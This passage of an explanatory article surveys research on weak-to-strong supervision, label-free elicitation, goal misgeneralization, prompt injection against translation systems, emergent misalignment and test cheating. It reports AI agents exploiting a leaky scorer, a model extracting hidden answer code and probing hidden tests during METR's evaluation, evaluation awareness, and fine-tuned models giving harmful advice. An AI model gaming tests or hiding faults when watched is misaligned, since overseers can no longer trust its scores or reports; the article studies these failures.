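| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap |
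| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Further training on the text of the replies, which added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, which is surprising because training rewarded the students only for agreeing with those supervisors. But the result was worst when the task was to predict people's preferences, where students recovered only about a tenth of the gap. That task was the closest to real use, because developers train chatbots with models that predict people's preferences.

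Whether a student can outperform its supervisor depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Suppose a weak translation model drops the word "not" from 30% of negative sentences at random. Nothing in a sentence predicts the error, so the most accurate choice for the student is still to translate the "not". If the weak model instead drops it from every question, the student can learn the omission as a rule. "Translate as the supervisor would" then fits the labels better than "translate correctly" does.

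Students did copy some errors. They often agreed with their supervisors more than the supervisors agreed with the correct answers. On the preference task, when the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the hidden answers.

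The confidence method reduced the copying. It adds a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them.

Later theory agrees with much of this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and warns against training for too long on weak labels. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitably pretrained student first improves and then stalls at a level set by its supervisor's bias, meaning the student can average away random errors but not systematic ones.

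Bad labels do more harm under distribution shift. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to learn which weak labels to trust, cites evidence that confident wrong labels can ruin the student's training entirely under such a shift. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors and has the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although nothing in the training identified which one that was.

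### Automated researchers and a leaky scorer

The most impressive result so far comes from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with 4 billion on choosing the better of two chatbot replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 0.97.

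The agents had no access to the answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, which let them recover some of the answers. For each of the five questions they were least certain about, agents changed only that prediction and checked which version scored higher. They also tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score highest. On a mathematics task, they found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without using either the weak labels or the strong model's abilities.

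None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. They based the headline result on the chat task because it was harder to exploit, but they concede that unlimited scoring in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The best method would therefore probably achieve less than 0.97 on fresh questions.

Testing the methods on other tasks gives a better idea of their value. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while a second method worked on mathematics but failed on code. The researchers then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they extracted the model's preferences poorly, and don't think the result shows a fundamental limit.

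Human researchers can leak answers in the same way, only more slowly. Burns and colleagues say they checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development. They guarded against this by leaving GPT-4 and about half the language tasks untouched until the end.

### Training on easy questions

Another approach avoids wrong labels by training a model only on questions that people can answer reliably. Researchers hope the model will also do well on harder questions, a result they call *easy-to-hard generalization*.

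*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) uses MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The training data include solutions for levels 1 to 3 but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. The paper separately studies models that write solutions and models that judge them. If judging carries over to hard problems better than writing does, a judge trained on easy problems could help improve the writer on hard ones.

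*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) measures success much as Burns and colleagues do, by the share of a performance gap that is recovered. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right without any training on the task, 80% after training on hard questions and 74% after training on easy ones. Training on easy questions has recovered $24/30$, or 80%, of the gap. The paper reports recovery of 70–100%, though the share may begin to fall when the test questions are much harder than the training questions. Easy data can be the better choice in practice, because labels for hard questions tend to be more expensive and contain more errors.

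The paper concludes that supervising models on tasks too hard for people may be easier than researchers had thought. However, several reasonable measures of difficulty identified different questions as the hardest, so "harder" can refer to more than one kind of shift. For example, a long sum may be hard for a person in a different way from a sum that involves an unfamiliar concept.

For Klingon, the easy questions could be translations between languages that people do know. One would train the model on pairs such as English and Chinese or English and Finnish, and hope that it then translates Klingon honestly too. The wrong-language outputs in the zero-shot experiments suggest that what the model learns may not carry over to a new language pair.

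### Training without any labels

*Unsupervised elicitation* uses no outside labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false and then fine-tune it on its own labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D)$$

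The sum is high if the model can predict each label $y_i$ from the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count.

Suppose a model is given four claims about French: that "chat noir" means "black cat", that "chat noir" means "black dog", that "chien blanc" means "white dog", and that "chien blanc" means "white cat". At most one claim about each phrase can be true. Labelling "black cat" and "white cat" as true involves no contradiction, but a model that has learned some French can't easily predict either label from the other. Labelling "black cat" and "white dog" as true fits the concept of correct translation, which the model already has, so this choice should score higher.

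With thousands of claims, there are too many combinations of labels to try them all. ICM starts by randomly labeling about eight claims, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that lowers it, which helps it recover from a bad start.

These are the accuracies of Llama 3.1 models after fine-tuning, with an older label-free method called CCS for comparison:

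| Task | Trained on outside labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

(The outside labels are correct answers except on Alpaca, where they come from one human annotator per item.)

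The results looked so good that Wen and colleagues suspected they had accidentally trained on the real labels. They copied the data into a new file without labels and ran the method again, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model. They also tried labels with the same number of errors placed at random, which gave clearly worse results.

ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because that preference isn't prominent in the model.

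They also used a version of the method to train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it did about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because the scores came from another Anthropic model rather than from known answers.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for such results. It shows that searching for coherent answers works when the pretrained model already approximates the process that produced the data well. On this account, pretraining supplies most of the information, and the search for coherence extracts it.

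### Harder conditions for easy-to-hard and label-free training

The benchmarks behind these successes may have been unusually favorable to the methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free and easy-to-hard methods under three conditions that seem likely in real use. They used a method related to ICM that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate as ICM, along with several methods that read a model's internal activations.

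The methods can pick up on a feature that is more prominent than truth. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

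Canavan and colleagues tested methods that had to learn to tell malicious computer commands from safe ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from these examples scored above 0.75. A detector trained on labelled easy questions scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

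When mathematical claims were mixed with political opinions, which have no correct answer, the methods assigned about as much confidence to the opinions as to the mathematical claims. They should have assigned high confidence only to the mathematical claims.

Combining several methods helped in some cases, but nothing worked reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model, and they concede that mixing arithmetic with politics isn't realistic. The tests also used Llama models from 2024 that had to answer without writing out their reasoning. Newer models may do better, but scale won't necessarily solve the first problem, because a stronger model may also represent people's opinions more clearly.

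### Can the results carry over to tasks without answers?

Even when the trainer can't see the correct answers, the model may have seen them in pretraining, because GSM8K and TruthfulQA are public. Wen and colleagues reply that the data for their assistant were certainly not in Claude's pretraining corpus, so memorization is unlikely to explain that result. But the corpus still contained many examples of people explaining what is true or helpful.

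Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage* and agree that it could make their results too optimistic. They partly addressed it with an experiment in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised students that had been pretrained on images without labels. The students still did much better than AlexNet, so weak labels can bring out an ability even when pretraining included no examples of it. The same test would be useful for translation, using a model trained from scratch on two languages with all bilingual text removed, including text that is bilingual by accident.

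A weak model's errors may also differ from a person's. Pretraining on human writing makes a model good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes, whereas the student models of Burns and colleagues had little training in predicting the outputs of small language models. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be much easier than copying a weak model. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this too, and suggest checking it by having schoolchildren supervise a strong model. In their first experiments with artificial errors, student models generalized better when the errors were hard to copy, though rewarding confidence could help even when the errors were easy to copy.

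Evidence from real people is limited. For the task about blog posts, five annotators labelled 48 training examples, and only 53.8% of their labels were right. Llama did much worse when prompted with these labels than with ICM's. But the labels were close to random, so we can learn little from the result about whether the model would copy a consistent human mistake. The drop that Canavan and colleagues found when a character agreed with a solution is more worrying, because it shows that a person's opinion can affect what these methods extract more than the truth does.

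It is also hard to know which method to trust when the correct answers are unavailable. Researchers chose ICM, the confidence method and the methods the agents invented because they scored well on tasks with known answers. If a method fails on a real task for a reason Canavan and colleagues studied, no score will show it, and they warn that the failure could go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

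Burns and colleagues accept that high benchmark scores won't justify enough trust, and that researchers also need to understand when and why a method works. They suggest looking for signs of success that can be checked without knowing the correct answers, such as whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. A Klingon translator that gives "qapla" a different meaning in every sentence is probably wrong, but one that always softens insults could pass this check while still mistranslating them.

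## Experiments in which scores stay high while behaviour changes

A translation model that softens every insult may have learned to please its readers instead of translating faithfully. This kind of goal misgeneralization is easier to study in a video game, where researchers can move the goal and see where the player goes. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiments designed to demonstrate goal misgeneralization.

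### An agent that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network (the *agent*) to play it. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorizing one sequence of moves. After training, the agent was good at reaching the end.

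The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to run right, which had always led to the coin in training. A test on new levels with the coin in its usual place would not have revealed this.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes touch it by accident. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), who repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization*, therefore also tested their agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost the same reward as it did with a visible one. The agent in the original experiment missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if it had ignored the coin completely, so the coin may have had a small influence on it.

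A little variety in training fixed most of the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. In the repeat experiment, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough.

The agent might have learned to run right, or it might have learned to head for the wall beside the coin. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports the first description. But the *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

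### A definition that requires ability

Shah and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, wanted a definition that also covers models trained without rewards. It depends on two other terms:

- A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning could mean a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.
- A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in some setting if it already does the corresponding task well there, without any tuning.

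Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model trained on correct feedback can do the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal, not the intended one. The capability condition excludes models that are merely incompetent. The definition doesn't require the model to want anything or to represent a goal internally.

In one example, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, had to evaluate expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by asking a user for the unknown values. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the user asked for $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" The user answered "6", and Gopher gave the correct result, 8.

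The examples fit both the goal of asking only for unknown values and the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The prompt included an instruction to give the result once all the values were known, but Gopher's behaviour fitted the second goal.

A benchmark that checked only the final number would give Gopher full marks, while one that checked only its first reply would mark it wrong. A reader of the second score might conclude that Gopher couldn't add 6 and 2. Someone has to read the whole dialogue to identify the problem.

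It can be hard to tell whether the training feedback was correct, as the definition requires. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, gave a user tips for stealing from a grocery store, although its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It may have learned to give informative answers whatever the question. But the people who rated its training answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers. In that case the feedback was incorrect, a problem called *specification gaming*. Shah and colleagues do not decide between these explanations.

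### Test items that separate the goals

Goal misgeneralization is a form of underdetermination, since the training data fit more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that training in such an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in other environments. As with other competing rules, a test can detect the wrong goal only if it includes items on which the goals require different outputs, such as a level where the coin has been moved or the wall has been made permeable.

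*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such game levels *distinguishing levels*. Low reward on them could also come from incompetence, so the paper reports two further checks. The agents played well on levels where the goals agreed, and on the distinguishing levels they scored well by the standard of the wrong goal. The same design works for any benchmark with known answers:

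| Items where the goals agree | Items where the goals differ | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Output fits the intended goal | The model generalized as intended |
| Right | Output fits the other goal | Goal misgeneralization |
| Right | Output fits neither | Capability failure on the new items |
| Wrong | Any | The model never learned the task well |

The evaluator has to think of the other goal first, and may have to write the separating items deliberately, as with a challenge set.

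The evaluator also has to know which goal was intended. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure if the agent was supposed to collect lines, but nothing in its training indicated that shape mattered more than colour.

### Translating a question or answering it

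Developers train general language models to answer questions and follow instructions, and people also use them to translate. These roles can conflict when the source text contains a question. A system translating "What is the capital of France?" into French should write "Quelle est la capitale de la France ?", but an assistant answering the question would write "Paris".

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) tested this on the systems in the WMT24 competition, in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*. They used questions from TruthfulQA, first by themselves and then with added text that requested an answer instead of a translation. The correct output was always a translation of everything, including the request. A language model judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or neither. These are the results for the simplest kind of request:

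| Type of system | Plain question: translated | Plain question: answered | With request: translated | With request: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 6% | 48% | 46% |
| Language models fine-tuned to translate | 93% | 6% | 65% | 26% |
| Commercial online services | 91% | 7% | 76% | 14% |
| Other submitted systems | 62% | 6% | 40% | 22% |

The general language models (BLEU 43.7) and the online services (BLEU 42.9) translated plain questions almost equally well. With the request added, the general models answered the questions instead of translating them about three times as often. They could translate the same questions without the request, so these answers look more like the result of a wrong goal than a lack of ability.

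Results for four more elaborate kinds of request were more mixed. On average, between a quarter and a third of the outputs were neither translations nor answers, which suggests confusion.

BLEU fell to 17.5 for the general models when the request was added, but a low BLEU score doesn't show whether the output is an answer, nonsense or a differently worded translation. Miceli-Barone and Sun therefore added more specific checks. One tested whether the output ended with a question mark. Another compared each output with both the reference translation and a set of reference answers, so that each goal had its own expected output.

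The second check's results depend on the metric. On plain questions, it recognized 93% of the general models' outputs as translations with chrF++, but only 69% with BLEU. The judge also made mistakes, and no people checked the outputs. On plain questions, the judge classed 6–7% of the outputs from each of the four types of system as answers, and some of these may be misclassified.

Systems with higher BLEU scores on plain questions tended to resist the requests better, but the scores explained only about 14% of the variation. An ordinary translation score was therefore a poor guide to whether a system would keep translating. The systems were from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

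### Narrow fine-tuning and broad changes in conduct

A model can keep its benchmark scores while its behaviour changes on tasks the benchmarks don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for the eradication of humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

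In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with other training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Fine-tuning on correct answers didn't have this effect, so the cause was the content of the answers rather than fine-tuning in general.

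Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice also caused broad misalignment. Rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in real coding tasks did not have this effect, though it increased deception and sabotage of oversight. The effect of the insecure code disappeared after further training on just 200 harmless examples.

Later experiments often produced high rates of harmful answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 27–35% of unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the rate for Llama-3.3-70B rose from 0% to 40.7% after training on risky financial advice.

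The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions and the judge. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) reports rates from 3.7% to 12.9% for the same outputs, depending on the judge and threshold.

Gupta and colleagues also consider whether fine-tuned models give bad answers simply because fine-tuning has damaged their abilities. Betley and colleagues had found that scores on certain standard benchmarks did not drop much, but Gupta and colleagues point out that few studies have checked a broader set of abilities.

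Domingues and colleagues then measured both conduct and ability. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out test items from the same domain as the training data. If a model showed some behaviour at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they calculated the shift as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

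A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5 because it covers half the distance to 100%. Three fixed-output benchmarks measured ability: science questions, GSM8K, and instructions that a program can check. The table shows averages over all 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift towards bad behaviour | Change in benchmark score (points) | Change in share of coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
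| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

For four of the models, behaviour got clearly worse while the benchmark scores changed by less than two points. Someone who tracked only those scores would have missed the decline. The result for Ministral is less clear because the model also lost some ability.

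Qwen3-8B's benchmark scores rose slightly while its share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 points, so the benchmarks failed to detect a loss of quality as well as the change in conduct. Gains on some datasets may also offset losses on others in the averages. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. The fine-tuning method adjusted fewer parts of this model than of the others, and Domingues and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason.

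Tests for misalignment can also miss changes. Many studies use the same eight questions from Betley and colleagues, on which models fine-tuned on insecure code or wrong mathematics gave no misaligned answers on average. On the larger test, the models trained on insecure code shifted by 0.18 in discrimination, and those trained on wrong mathematics shifted by 0.31 in deception. A score of zero on the eight questions is therefore weak evidence that a model's behaviour is unchanged.

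### Passing a test by cheating

A correct output can come from behaviour that the test's designers didn't want. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

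METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. The result depends heavily on how one counts such attempts:

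| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The success rate depends on how we count cheating. Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. Leaving out the cheating attempts gives four out of seven, or 57%.

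None of these rules measures what the model could do without cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task if it had found no loophole. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out can remove the most useful data, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with no results for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

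The model's goal could be to solve the task or to pass the test. Both usually require the same output, so the evaluator has to inspect how the model got its result. METR could read the model's written reasoning, but the estimate still depends on how much of the cheating it detected.

A fixed-output test could catch some cheating if its designers planted a wrong answer where only a cheating model would look. A model that copied that answer instead of solving the task would be marked wrong. This wouldn't detect a model that altered the scoring program or used some other loophole.

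A model with *evaluation awareness* recognizes that it is being tested, and may behave differently in actual use. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and warns that a future model with fewer visible faults may have learned to hide them.

### Are these really failures of goals?

The distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of ability is often hard to apply. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) gives the example of a skin-cancer classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of malignancy. The classifier could be described as competent at detecting rulers or as incompetent at detecting cancer. Both descriptions fit its outputs, and researchers can't establish from the outputs alone that it has any goal.

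To apply Shah and colleagues' definition of capability, which they call provisional, one could fine-tune the classifier on a few photographs without rulers and compare it with a new model trained on the same photographs. If the old classifier quickly became much better than the new one, it would count as capable. But "quickly" has no precise meaning, and the old classifier might have an advantage just because it had learned to recognize edges and textures.

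Langosco and colleagues agree that the distinction is difficult in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, they propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$ through an environment. In the first, the agent is pursuing some reward $R$. In the second, it is a *device* $d$, which follows a fixed rule for what to do in each situation without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

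$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ is the prior probability of each reward or device. If the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization.

Langosco and colleagues calculated the probability that a player in a small grid was pursuing a goal. It was more than 99.9% for a player that went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that got stuck after starting from a new position. The method works in a grid because one can list every square as a possible goal. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and that it is hard to choose sensible prior probabilities.

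The distinction is still useful because the consequences can be very different. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert player. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and achieved nothing. When they replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could see that it was losing points. Because it could still navigate, it ended up with a score far below that of an agent that moved at random.

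These experiments don't show how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it, and in 2023 Hadshar found no evidence that it had caused real-world harm. Emergent misalignment has mostly required deliberately bad training data. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.
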